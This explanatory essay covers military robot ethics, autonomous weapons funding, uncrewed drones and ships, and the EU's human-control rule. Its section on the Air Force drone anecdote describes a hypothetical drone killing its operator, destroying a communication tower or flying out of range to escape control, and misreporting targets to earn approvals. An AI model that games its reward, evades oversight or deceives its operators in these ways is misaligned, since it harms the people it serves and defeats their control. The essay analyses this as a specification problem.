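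A robot's refusal matters less if the operator can override it, as with Arkin's governor. Its effect may then depend on whether the objection changes the operator's mind. In 2014 Briggs and Scheutz published an experiment on how a robot's displays of protest and distress affect human behaviour. Participants told a Nao robot to find and knock down coloured towers made of soda cans. A hidden person controlled the robot, a method called "Wizard of Oz", so the experiment could test how people react to a protest but not whether a robot can determine when to protest.

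In a 2015 study, Malle, Scheutz and three colleagues found that people apply different moral norms to a robot than to a human when either must decide whether to sacrifice one person for the good of many. If that also holds in war, copying a good soldier's judgement would not be enough to make a robot's decisions acceptable. Arkin's survey supports this, since most respondents wanted robots to meet higher standards than soldiers.

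The Navy grant may not have paid for all of this work. Tufts University lists the paper on refusing commands and both studies among the project's publications, but the list also includes papers from 2011 and 2012, before the award. The paper on refusing commands names no funder. The protest experiment was published in the year of the award, so the researchers probably did much of the work before the grant. The grant is more likely to have funded Malle's study, because it appeared a year later and he was one of the project's leaders.

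### ASIMOV, a programme to measure ethical performance

DARPA named its own programme after Asimov. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (January 2024) invited researchers to submit proposals for developing tests that would measure how ethically difficult a future task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. The programme does not aim to build a weapon or an ethical governor.

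The two measurements should be considered together. Suppose a robot guards a bridge. In the easiest version of the task, uniformed enemy soldiers approach along an empty road. Testers could then add a farmer's truck, remove the uniforms, or put errors in the robot's map, and record when it starts to make mistakes. A robot that does well on the empty road might be unfit for a bridge that civilians use every day.

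DARPA asked for software that can quickly generate many such variations of increasing difficulty. According to The New Republic, the programme's instructions also include checking how a system performs when its initial assumptions are wrong. That would be a useful test for Arkin's simulated drone, which protected the funeral only because the cemetery was on its map.

The standard is the Pentagon's five AI principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the planned benchmark to technology readiness levels, a widely used scale from the 1970s that rates how mature a technology is. The military's testers, who check equipment during development and before fielding, would use the benchmark.

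An accepted scale could matter more to weapons buyers than the Navy grant did. Directive 3000.09 does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", and some AI projects' requirements do not match the five principles. With a scale, a programme office could require a minimum score, just as it requires a minimum speed or range. But a score can also mislead, because companies would have a reason to design for the test, and a high average might hide one kind of mistake that the robot makes every time.

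DARPA (2024) announced in December that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. CoVar, a Virginia company, received one worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*. The New Republic lists the weapons makers RTX, formerly Raytheon, and Lockheed Martin as recipients too. Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) describes a contract for academics there and at the University of New South Wales.

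DARPA's budget request included $5 million for the programme in 2024 and $22 million in 2025. Keller describes a 24-month programme with two phases. If work began around the time of the awards in late 2024, it would finish around the end of 2026.

### Whether the research makes killing look ethical

Some critics suspect that such projects mainly help the military justify what it already wants to do. According to Lin and colleagues, Noel Sharkey raised a version of this objection in 2007, warning that defence organisations could cite the ethicists they employ and carry on without a real plan to reduce the risks. Sharkey also doubts that the research can succeed. He told Defense One in 2014 that a robot might have rules of ethics installed "but it won't really care".

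Lin and colleagues, whose work was funded by a Navy grant, reply that the military has practical reasons to take the problems seriously. They add that outsiders could judge its sincerity by how much it spends on ethics research and whether it follows the advice. They admit that people could already have been harmed by the time anyone noticed the military was ignoring the advice.

The spending is modest by that test. The Navy grant averaged $1.5 million a year, shared by five universities. DARPA planned to spend $22 million on ASIMOV in 2025, enough to buy about seven Robotic Combat Vehicles at the price that helped end that programme. The 2023 directive follows the advice only in part, since it requires thorough testing but allows weapons that target people.

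ASIMOV's contractors have also drawn criticism. A philosopher from a rejected team complained to The New Republic that Raytheon was getting money to work out the ethics of weapons that Raytheon would make. Peter Asaro was less surprised. When asked whether it worried him that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he replied, "I mean, they do anyway." Contractors know how their systems fail, which is a reason to involve them in designing tests, but it would be harder to defend letting a company evaluate its own weapon.

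Asaro's main objection is to measuring morality. AI can practise a task billions of times, he argues, but people develop moral character over a lifetime by making occasional bad decisions and learning from them. This is a strong objection to using a score to show whether a machine is moral, but a weaker one to testing whether it notices a surrender or stops at a boundary, because testers can check those behaviours without settling what morality is.

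Jeremy Davis, a philosopher at the University of Georgia who also applied for ASIMOV funding, fears that soldiers will excuse a killing by saying the computer told them to. An official ethics rating could make that excuse more tempting, because a soldier could claim that the military had certified the computer's judgement.

Rebecca Crootof, a University of Richmond professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, defends the programme on more limited grounds. She says it would be useful to show "more definitively whether or not we can or can't" capture ethics in a computer, without claiming that DARPA believes it can be done. A negative result would be valuable if it stopped somebody from fielding an unsuitable weapon. The New Republic suggests that DARPA may already expect failure because it split the work into smaller awards, but that is weak evidence, since an agency that did not know which approach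 would work would also choose to award seven contracts for seven approaches.

Malle responds to people unnerved by moral robots by arguing that, if robots are going to make decisions that affect people, keeping them amoral "would simply be unethical". This argument is convincing for a robot that looks after the sick, but for weapons it rests on the assumption that armies will build the robots anyway, which critics who want a ban reject.

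### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In the story, as PolitiFact recounts it, a drone in a simulation had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final instruction. The drone earned points for destroying sites. When the operator told it not to attack one, it killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. After the trainers taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to stop it.

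The simulation never happened. After the story spread, the society published a correction on 2 June in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*. He still called the outcome plausible in a remark the society emailed to Vice.

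The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved, but it is a good illustration of a badly specified goal. Suppose a drone earns ten points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator forbids attacks on four of the ten sites. The drone scores 60 if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator and destroys every site.

The trainers now subtract 50 points for killing the operator, which lowers the score for doing so to 50 and makes obeying the better choice. But a drone that destroys the tower still scores 100, because nobody has set a penalty for that. If the trainers added one, the drone might fly out of radio range instead, because the points would still reward any way of escaping control that they hadn't penalised.

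A better rule would award points only for sites the operator has approved. The drone could then earn no more points after cutting the link. But it would still have a reason to obtain approvals, perhaps by reporting a doubtful target as certain.

The drone would also have to learn this behavior in training. Software trained by trial and error repeats actions that have earned it points, so the simulation would have to include an operator and a tower that the drone could destroy. If it did, the drone could attack its own side without anger or any wish to survive. Arkin considered the lack of a survival instinct an advantage, but it would not prevent such an attack.

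Disobedience here also has a different effect from the refusals that Briggs and Scheutz studied. A drone that evades an order to stop keeps killing, whereas refusing an order to attack means holding fire. A robot could apply the five conditions to "stop" like any other command, so the designers of an armed robot would need to make sure that it could never reject an order to stop.

Hamilton's story makes sense only if the drone was allowed to attack unless somebody stopped it. If it had needed a signal approving each attack, destroying the tower would have ended its mission. SWORDS worked in this safer way, firing its gun only when an operator pressed the button. But an enemy can disarm a drone that needs a signal by jamming its radio, which gives armies a reason to want drones that can attack without one.

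## Expendable drones and long-endurance uncrewed ships

Armies can also deal with jamming and air defences by sending so many cheap drones that losing most of them does not matter. In August 2023 the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, an initiative to keep pace with China by fielding thousands of drones within two years. She wanted machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many", as Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*.

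The Pentagon calls such drones "attritable", meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. An attritable drone may return and fly again, whereas an expendable one, such as a flying bomb, never does. Both words fit Singer's remark about robots that don't care about their own existence, though they describe the owner's indifference to losing the drone. Neither term specifies a maximum price or an acceptable loss rate.

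Replicator missed its deadline. DroneXL (2026) cites a Washington Times review that found the programme seemed to have fielded hundreds of drones, not thousands, by August 2025. The exact number is classified. The Pentagon then moved the whole portfolio to a new body under Special Operations Command, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

### The $55 billion request

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, the budget year that ended in September. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

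That percentage exaggerates the growth, because much of the money would pay for work that other offices used to fund. An official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request combines "all unmanned efforts", from procurement to training and maintenance. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) gives a better baseline, the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems across all its offices in fiscal 2026. The new request is about four times that amount, though the two categories may not match exactly.

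Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, described DAWG as a "pathfinder" that tests companies' drones and control software, and said the armed services would run many of the programmes. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said the request was for research money because the group would develop new capabilities within weeks instead of buying one fixed design for years.

This makes sense when drone technology changes so fast, but it leaves outsiders with little information. DAWG has published nothing like a conventional programme's specification, which sets thresholds for range, reliability and perhaps survival. Its director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, told a conference in September 2026 that all its systems are classified. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* reports that the public budget papers contain little about what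 most of the requested money would support, which makes the spending harder for Congress to oversee.

### What Congress has approved

Only $1 billion of DAWG's request was in the ordinary annual budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. By early December 2026 Congress had approved neither part.

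| Sum for DAWG | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2026 budget | $225.9 million | Approved |
| Fiscal 2027 request, ordinary budget | $1 billion | Requested |
| Fiscal 2027 request, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | Requested, with no bill passed |
| House appropriators' bill | $1 billion | Approved in committee only |
| Senate appropriators' draft | $3 billion in additional funding | Draft |

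In July the House passed a budget plan that allowed $60 billion of reconciliation money for all of defence, far less than the $350 billion the administration wanted. The Senate postponed its vote. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the $350 billion bill was unlikely to pass before they take control in January. President Trump still insists that his defence request "cannot be cut".

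Some of the money may come through the ordinary budget instead. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican majority released a bill with an additional $3 billion for DAWG. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, describes this money as spread across the armed services. If it comes on top of the $1 billion request, the total would be almost 18 times DAWG's 2026 budget, but about 7% of the full amount the Pentagon requested for DAWG.

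The senators have a reasonable objection to one-time funding. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee argues that companies invest in factories when they expect steady orders. It also points out that almost a year after Congress provided the previous reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it.

Congress also writes an annual authorisation act, which sets policy and recommends amounts but does not provide the money. Both the House version and the Senate committee's version accept the $1 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the Senate version would restrict DAWG's funds, along with Hegseth's travel budget, until the Pentagon delivers reports that earlier acts required.

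A stopgap law keeps most programmes at their 2026 funding level until 11 December and bars the Pentagon from starting new defence production or raising production rates, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Marks warned in September that the group would lose momentum if it did not get "something", as Breaking Defense reported in *'Truly concerns me': DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill 'momentum'* (2026). The $55 billion is therefore good evidence of what the administration wants, but the United States has not agreed to spend it.

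### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth proposed on 30 September 2026 does not exist yet either. Under the November memo that Vincent obtained, Project Agincourt is to send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the headquarters ready for its first operations by 1 October 2027.

According to the National Law Review, the president can create a new combatant command himself and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. Vincent writes that a new command needs authorisation in law, but the Review's account is more specific and probably right. The Senate would still have to confirm a four-star commander, and Congress may have to pass a law before the command can have the independent budget and buying powers that Hegseth described. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed its own robotic command,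 also under a four-star officer, with more limited power to buy weapons.

Project Agincourt's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want contests and combat to partly replace written requirements. In an October letter reported by MeriTalk, they wrote that performance in competitions, exercises and combat will determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. The Drone Dominance Program, a series of Pentagon buying contests, already works much like this. In September, the Utah company Vector earned an order for 5,000 drones by finishing fourth among the program's long-range strike drones.

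A contest can expose a drone that works in theory but not in practice, but the scoring determines which behaviour it rewards. If the judges count targets destroyed per dollar, a drone that breaks off its attack because a bus has stopped beside the target scores the same as one that missed. The organisers could also give credit for correctly calling off an attack, though the letter, as MeriTalk reports it, does not mention this.

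The command's official mission includes "winning the cost exchange". As an example of losing it, Marks described an enemy attacking a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone. Even if 1,000 such drones failed for each one that sank a ship, the attacker would spend only about $100 million per ship sunk.

### What it costs to lose a robot

The same kind of arithmetic shows when it is worth protecting a robot. Suppose a robot costs C and its owner loses it on a fraction q of its sorties, a sortie being a single mission. If the risk is the same each time, the robot lasts an average of 1/q sorties, so the hardware cost of each one is:

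C ÷ (1/q) = C × q

Protection usually raises C and lowers q. It pays for itself only if the product falls. Here are some invented numbers:

| Robot | Price (C) | Sorties that end in loss (q) | Hardware cost per sortie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-way drone | $40,000 | 100% | $40,000 |
| Reusable aircraft | $20 million | 1% | $200,000 |
| Reusable aircraft with good protection | $24 million | 0.5% | $120,000 |
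| Reusable aircraft with poor protection | $24 million | 0.9% | $216,000 |

Decoys and jammers that add $4 million to the aircraft's price save money if they halve its losses, but they cost more than they save if they prevent only one loss in ten. Without them, the aircraft would have to survive 499 of every 500 sorties to match the one-way drone's hardware cost.

Equipping a one-way drone to return home would waste money, but protecting it on the way to its target can be worth the expense. If a drone costs $40,000 and only one in four gets through, each hit costs $160,000. Suppose a better antenna adds $10,000 to the price and lets half of the drones get through the enemy's jamming. Each hit then costs $100,000.

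The formula leaves out fuel, operators, weapons and the value of what the robot achieves. It also treats a lost robot as if the owner could replace it at once, which is untrue of an aircraft that takes two years to build. And the enemy might capture the robot and learn from it. If a capture costs K in lost secrets and happens on a fraction r of sorties, the expected cost becomes:

C × q + K × r

For a simple flying bomb K may be close to zero. For an uncrewed warship it could exceed the price of the ship.

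### LUCAS and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is close to the first row of the table. It is a one-way attack drone that the Arizona company SpektreWorks modelled on Iran's Shahed-136, and it costs about $35,000. American forces deployed it to the Middle East in late 2025 and used it against Iran in 2026. It needs no landing gear or fuel for a return flight, and any requirement that it survive would apply to the outward flight.

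The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is a reusable uncrewed jet that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its piloted fighters. General Atomics and Anduril have each built a version. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary who launched the programme, wanted each aircraft to cost roughly $25 million to $30 million, between a quarter and a third of the price of an F-35 fighter. The 2027 request for the CCA is $2.58 billion, all in the ordinary budget, and the congressional bills so far would provide or authorise nearly all of it.

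At $25 million, a CCA would have to fly about 700 sorties per loss to match the hardware cost of sending a LUCAS each time. But LUCAS can only crash into something, while a CCA could carry air-to-air missiles, jam a radar or scout ahead and then do it again the next day, so a fairer comparison is with a piloted fighter, the Air Force's alternative. If an F-35 costs $90 million and a CCA $30 million, the Air Force could lose CCAs three times as often as F-35s for the same hardware cost, without losing a pilot.

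This explains why the Air Force describes the CCA as stealthy and also talks about accepting losses. It wants to make the aircraft survivable only to the extent that this is worth the money. No public requirement includes an acceptable loss rate.

Losing a robot can be expensive even when nobody dies. AP reported in April 2025 that Houthi fighters in Yemen had shot down seven Reaper drones in less than six weeks, a loss of more than $200 million. At around $30 million each, the drones were too expensive to be treated as disposable. Singer's description fits LUCAS almost perfectly but fits the CCA only in part.

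Making drones cheap also weakens Arkin's argument that a robot with no need to protect itself can wait until its target is certain. A reusable drone can wait and then fly home if the target is still uncertain. A one-way drone runs out of fuel and is lost whether or not it attacks, so its owner has a reason to let it attack something. Designers can weaken this incentive by making the drone dive into empty ground or by fitting a parachute, but a parachute adds to the price.

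### Ships that have to run without a crew

The main danger to an uncrewed ship on a long voyage is a breakdown, because no one is aboard to make even quick repairs, such as replacing a blocked fuel filter. Requirements for these ships therefore concentrate on reliability.

DARPA launched Sea Hunter in 2016 to show that an uncrewed ship could follow submarines for months. It is 132 feet long, carries no weapons and cost about $20 million. In 2018 and 2019, it steered itself from San Diego to Hawaii and back with no one aboard for almost the entire voyage. Technicians from an escort ship boarded it briefly to check its electrical and propulsion systems, which it could not yet look after itself.

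DARPA's next ship, the 180-foot Defiant, has no bunks, corridors or other provision for people at sea. The agency wanted a ship that could spend a year at sea without human maintenance and still make at least 15 knots at the end. The designers assumed that some equipment would fail, so they added enough spare capacity for the ship to keep operating. If each engine had a 60% chance of lasting the year and any one engine could bring the ship home, the chance of having at least one working engine would be 84% with two engines and about 94% with three, provided they didn't all fail from the same cause, such as dirty fuel.

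In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, Congress required the Navy to run a representative propulsion system and electrical system on land for 720 continuous hours (30 days), without any repairs or maintenance, before its medium and large uncrewed ships could enter formal development. Lawmakers had seen the Navy struggle with earlier ships that went into production before their machinery worked. Engine makers later announced that their diesels had passed the test.

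One successful run is limited evidence that an engine is reliable. If breakdowns happen at random, the probability of running for t hours without one is e^(−t/M), where M is the average time between breakdowns. An engine that breaks down every 720 hours on average would pass a 720-hour test 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need to average about 6,800 hours between breakdowns. The test is therefore better at detecting bad engines than at confirming good ones. A year at sea is also about twelve times as long as the test.

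An uncrewed ship must also avoid other ships. The international collision regulations, known as COLREGs, apply to every vessel on the high seas. When two powered vessels cross, the one with the other on its right must give way, and the other should hold its course. Programmers can encode that fairly easily, and DARPA built Sea Hunter to follow the rules. It is harder to encode the duty to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", or the rule that a vessel holding its course must eventually act if the other fails to give way. An uncrewed ship may need to do both when it meets a fishing boat with its radar off and a tired skipper.

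Smaller drone boats have already had accidents. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a Navy test off California in which one boat stalled and another ran into it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters attributed the incidents, which involved no weapon or enemy, to software failures and human error.

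The proposed funding for these ships is small compared with the DAWG request. The Pentagon asked for about $430 million for uncrewed surface vessels in 2027. The amounts in congressional bills range from $280 million to $750 million, and none of the bills has been enacted.

### The seizures by China and Iran

On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The glider was measuring water conditions, and the USNS Bowditch, a survey ship with a civilian crew, was about to pick it up. The crew demanded the glider back by radio, but the Chinese ship sailed off with it. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning that no other state may board or seize it. China returned it on 20 December. The glider was worth about $150,000 and, according to the United States,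 collected only unclassified data.

Iran tried the same with larger craft in 2022. On 29 August a Revolutionary Guard ship in the Persian Gulf began towing a Saildrone Explorer, a wind-powered boat with cameras. The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the boat after about four hours. On 1 September an Iranian warship in the Red Sea lifted two more Saildrones out of the water, claiming they were a danger to shipping. It released them the next day after two American destroyers arrived. An American official said their cameras were missing.

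No one fired a shot in either year. The drones could not resist, and in 2022 they got away because crewed warships happened to be near enough to help. Their reliance on crewed ships undermines the case for uncrewed ships, which are supposed to patrol where the Navy has no crewed ships to spare.

An uncrewed ship could carry a gun, but the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles would not cover letting it select boarders as targets. Whether it should shoot people to save property is a harder question, because it has no crew whose lives it could be defending. Pentagon rules for armed guards allow deadly force to protect property that is vital to national security or inherently dangerous. A ship full of missiles could plausibly qualify, unlike a weather sensor. Arming the ship therefore strengthens the argument for defending it with force, but also makes it more dangerous to meet at sea.

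The formula suggests that the Navy should first reduce the value of what an enemy could take. Suppose an uncrewed ship costs $20 million, its secrets are worth another $100 million, and an enemy captures it on one voyage in 200. The expected loss per voyage is $100,000 for the ship and $500,000 for the secrets. If the ship could erase its codes and data when someone broke in, leaving only $10 million worth of secrets to capture, the expected loss from secrets would fall to $50,000. This would reduce the total expected loss more than a gun that prevented half the captures, without hurting anyone.

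Erasing data does not keep missiles out of an enemy's hands. Other possible measures are locked hatches, a hull that is hard to climb, loud warnings and water cannon. The ship could also sink itself, but that loses the whole ship and may pollute the sea, and doing it on a false alarm would be an expensive mistake. The other measures protect the machine for its owner's sake, while sinking destroys it to protect the owner's secrets. A ship should need an order to sink itself, as an Asimov robot would.

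### One operator and many drones

Armed services that buy drones by the thousand also need each person to control several at once, or they would need thousands of operators. DARPA tested this in its OFFSET swarm programme, which ended in 2021. A single commander supervised more than 100 small air and ground robots in a mock town by choosing from ready-made plans, such as surrounding a building. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues reported that sensors worn by the commanders showed an excessive workload only about 3% of the time.

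That is encouraging for surveillance, but the commanders were not approving real attacks. If one operator supervises 20 armed drones and each requests permission to attack once every ten minutes, the operator has 30 seconds per request and no time for anything else. Officials insist that humans will always control American weapons, but experts told Bajak that fast data processing and communication between machines will push people into supervisory roles, especially with swarms.

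In January 2026 the Pentagon offered $100 million in prizes for "orchestrator" software that turns a commander's plain-language instructions into tasks for many drones. How specific an order is affects whether the drones are autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. If a commander says "clear the harbour", the software might decide which boats to attack, which would make the drones autonomous weapons. If the commander marks three boats on a map and the software only decides which drone goes to which boat, they are semi-autonomous.

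Special forces soldiers in Alabama told Marks that they were using six to eight different drone systems in one exercise and wanted the military to pick one or two, because each needs different skills. Marks wants common controls and training, while West and Strasiser want each regional commander to choose a mix of drones suited to the area. Both aims can be met if different drones share the same controls. Otherwise, an operator who moves from Europe to the Pacific may have to learn a new way to stop an attack.

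### Lost links and permission to fire

The Pentagon has not published what DAWG's drones do when they lose contact with their operators. Among older systems, a Reaper that loses its link flies a preprogrammed route, normally back towards base, while a LUCAS sent to fixed coordinates can carry on because a person chose the target before launch. LUCAS drones that searched an area for launchers by themselves would need senior review.

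It is harder to specify what an uncrewed ship should do when it loses contact. If it stops, it becomes a hazard to other vessels and is easy to capture. If it heads home, it abandons its mission every time an enemy jams it. If it continues, it needs enough judgement to handle traffic and boarders alone. A sensible specification might let the ship keep sailing but lock its weapons, because it may have to steer around a tanker before an operator can respond, while a missile launch can usually wait.

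The Air Force says it plans to have a person decide whether a CCA uses lethal force. That person could be the pilot of a nearby fighter, who would assign a target and authorise the shot while the CCA flew itself into position. Because the pilot is much closer than an operator in the United States, the link is harder to jam, but the pilot would have to make these decisions while flying a fighter in combat.

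In 2021 the Navy fired a large missile, an SM-6, from a container on the deck of the *Ranger*, a supply vessel converted to sail without a crew. Its plans for large uncrewed ships left the decision to fire with a person. That is easier to arrange for missiles than for a gun used against boarders, because an operator ashore may have minutes to approve a missile launch but only seconds to judge whether the people climbing aboard are pirates or fishermen in trouble.

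None of these plans has the force of law, and the policy behind them is about to change. At a Senate hearing on the 2027 budget, Senator Joni Ernst said that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate", according to Military Times. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. He expects different rules for different levels of risk. A drone that clears mines would presumably get more freedom than one that hunts people, but he did not say which rules would apply to the swarms that DAWG wants to buy.

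## The European Defence Fund's condition of human control

American plans to leave the decision to fire with a person depend on policies that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. The European Union has put a similar condition into law, but only for money from the European Defence Fund, which pays companies and laboratories from several countries to research and develop military equipment together. The fund's founding law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), bars it from paying to develop "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over target selection and attack in strikes against humans.

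The condition is in Article 10(6), which also bars funding for anything whose use, development or production is prohibited by international law. *The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024) calls the regulation the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. Anna Turek, a data protection lawyer at the European Parliament, wrote the paper in a personal capacity for Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons. She argues that the separate sentence on autonomous weapons suggests lawmakers thought existing international law was not enough.

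The fund has €9.453 billion for 2021 to 2027, one-third for research and two-thirds for development. This covers every kind of defence technology, yet it is about a fifth of what the Pentagon requested for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for 2027 alone. A European government that wants an excluded weapon can still pay for it from its own budget.

The condition affects some national spending. The fund normally covers at most 20% of the cost of a prototype and 80% of the cost of testing, with higher rates for some projects, such as those that include small companies. Governments or companies pay the rest. The condition applies to the whole project, so a government that accepts EU help with a prototype accepts the condition for its own share too.

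### What the wording permits

The regulation defines 24 terms, but not "lethal autonomous weapon" or "meaningful human control". It does define "control", as decisive influence over a company, because it restricts the participation of foreign-controlled firms. Officials therefore have to work out what human control of a weapon means for each project.

The word "possibility" weakens the condition considerably. Suppose a consortium proposes a drone with one mode in which an operator approves every target and another in which the drone finds and attacks people by itself. The drone seems to meet the condition because a person could control its strikes, even if an army later used only the second mode. A stricter official could object that nobody has control once the drone is in that mode, and the text does not rule out that stricter reading.

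The weaker wording has a practical reason. The fund pays for design work, and the EU does not own the resulting weapons. The European Commission, which runs the fund, can check what a machine allows its operator to do, but not how an army uses it ten years later.

The regulation also does not specify when human control must be possible. If jamming cuts the operator's link to a drone in mid-flight, control was possible at launch but is no longer possible when the drone strikes.

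Human control must cover both the selection of targets and their engagement. A supervisor who can only call off an attack arguably controls the engagement but not the selection. The fund could therefore support an operator-supervised weapon that targets people only if the power to veto an attack is enough to meet this condition.

The condition covers only strikes "against humans", so it doesn't apply to strikes on equipment. The fund could support a drone that finds and attacks enemy radars by itself, as long as the project met the fund's other legal and ethical rules. An attack on a tank is most naturally read as a strike against a vehicle, but a lawyer could argue that it is also a strike against the crew inside. The American exemption for equipment is narrower because it applies mainly to defensive weapons.

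The exception for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures adds less than it seems to. A radar that detects missiles is not a weapon, and a gun that shoots down drones strikes equipment rather than people, so neither needs the exception. The exception would matter for a defensive weapon that fires at people, such as South Korea's sentry gun in automatic mode. "Countermeasure" usually refers to something that defeats an incoming weapon, so it probably does not cover that gun, but the regulation does not define the term.

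It is also unclear how early the condition applies. It probably covers research aimed at these weapons, because it is in the part of the regulation that applies to both research and development projects. But its wording covers actions "for the development of" the weapons, and the regulation treats research and development as different kinds of project, so a laboratory could claim that its software for recognising people is research and falls outside the condition.

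### Obedience and survival

The condition deals with obedience only through the word "control". It requires that a human be able to control the weapon but does not specify which human. A drone that anyone with a stolen radio could direct would still be under human control. The condition also does not address whether a machine may refuse an unlawful order.

The regulation is more specific about foreign influence. Countries outside the fund, and companies based in them, may not control or restrict the results of funded projects. This helps prevent a foreign supplier from limiting how a European army uses its robots, but the rule covers rights over technology and doesn't address whose commands a machine accepts.

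Article 10(6) contains no rule on whether a robot must survive, return home or resist capture. Any such requirement would come from the governments that plan to buy the robot. Before the fund supports a prototype, at least two countries must intend to buy the product or use the technology, and the countries involved must agree on common technical specifications. These specifications could require a robot to return to base after losing its communications link, or allow it to be expendable.

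### How the condition entered the law

The Commission's original proposal mentioned autonomous weapons only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law but creates no obligation. It stated that the eligibility of new weapons, including those designed to carry out lethal strikes "without any human control over the engagement decisions", should depend on developments in international law.

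In September 2018 the European Parliament called for an international ban on weapons that strike without meaningful human control. It then added a binding exclusion to the fund's regulation. The first version of the exclusion covered weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets", whether or not the targets were people. The words "possibility" and "against humans" appeared only in the final text. Lawmakers also kept a recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, that links eligibility to international law.

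All 27 member governments voted for the regulation. Turek sees this as evidence that they consider meaningful human control a workable legal test, even though some had opposed the phrase in international talks. The vote is weaker evidence than she suggests, because governments were voting on the whole fund, worth billions of euros, and could have accepted one paragraph they disliked to get the rest.

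The EU has amended the regulation twice, in February 2024 and December 2025, without changing Article 10(6). The second amendment opened the fund to Ukraine, so Ukrainian companies can now join projects on the same condition. The condition will expire with the fund at the end of 2027 unless lawmakers include it in any successor fund.

### How the Commission screens projects

Applicants begin the screening by assessing the ethics of their own project. In its 2021 guidelines, the Commission asks them which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous, and whether the AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the AI supports human decisions, they must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the process.

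The Commission then checks the answers with independent experts, some of whom must be recognised specialists in defence ethics. Proposals that raise serious issues can go through a longer assessment. The Commission can write conditions into the funding agreement, and it must reject any proposal it considers ethically unacceptable.

Applicants seeking funding for a patrol vehicle with a machine gun might report that the vehicle drives itself and suggests targets, but an operator fires the gun. The experts could ask how long the operator has to check each suggestion, and what the gun does if the link fails. The funding agreement could then require the gun to lock when the vehicle loses its signal, which would settle, for that contract, a question that Article 10(6) leaves open.

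The process relies heavily on what applicants disclose, which is its weakness. The regulation requires the Commission to make its ethics procedures "as transparent as possible" and to cover them in its interim evaluation of the fund, but it does not require the Commission to publish a decision for each project.

Robots that an army can arm later are especially hard to screen. The fund's predecessor, the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, gave about €30 million to iMUGS, a project led by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics to develop a modular uncrewed ground vehicle. The project used Milrem's THeMIS vehicle, which can carry supplies or a weapon station. The condition applies to weapons, so a project that developed only the vehicle and its navigation software would probably pass, and an army could add a weapon afterwards with its own money.

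### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

Article 36, the group that published Turek's paper, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a button whenever a computer says so is not really in control. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude such merely formal approval.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, discusses a 2024 *+972 Magazine* report that Israeli personnel had approved targets recommended by an AI system called Lavender after considering each for about 20 seconds. The Israeli military says that Lavender is only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and calls the magazine's figures baseless. If the report is right, a person approved each target but had little time to find a mistake. That might meet a requirement for "human control" but arguably not one for "meaningful human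 control".

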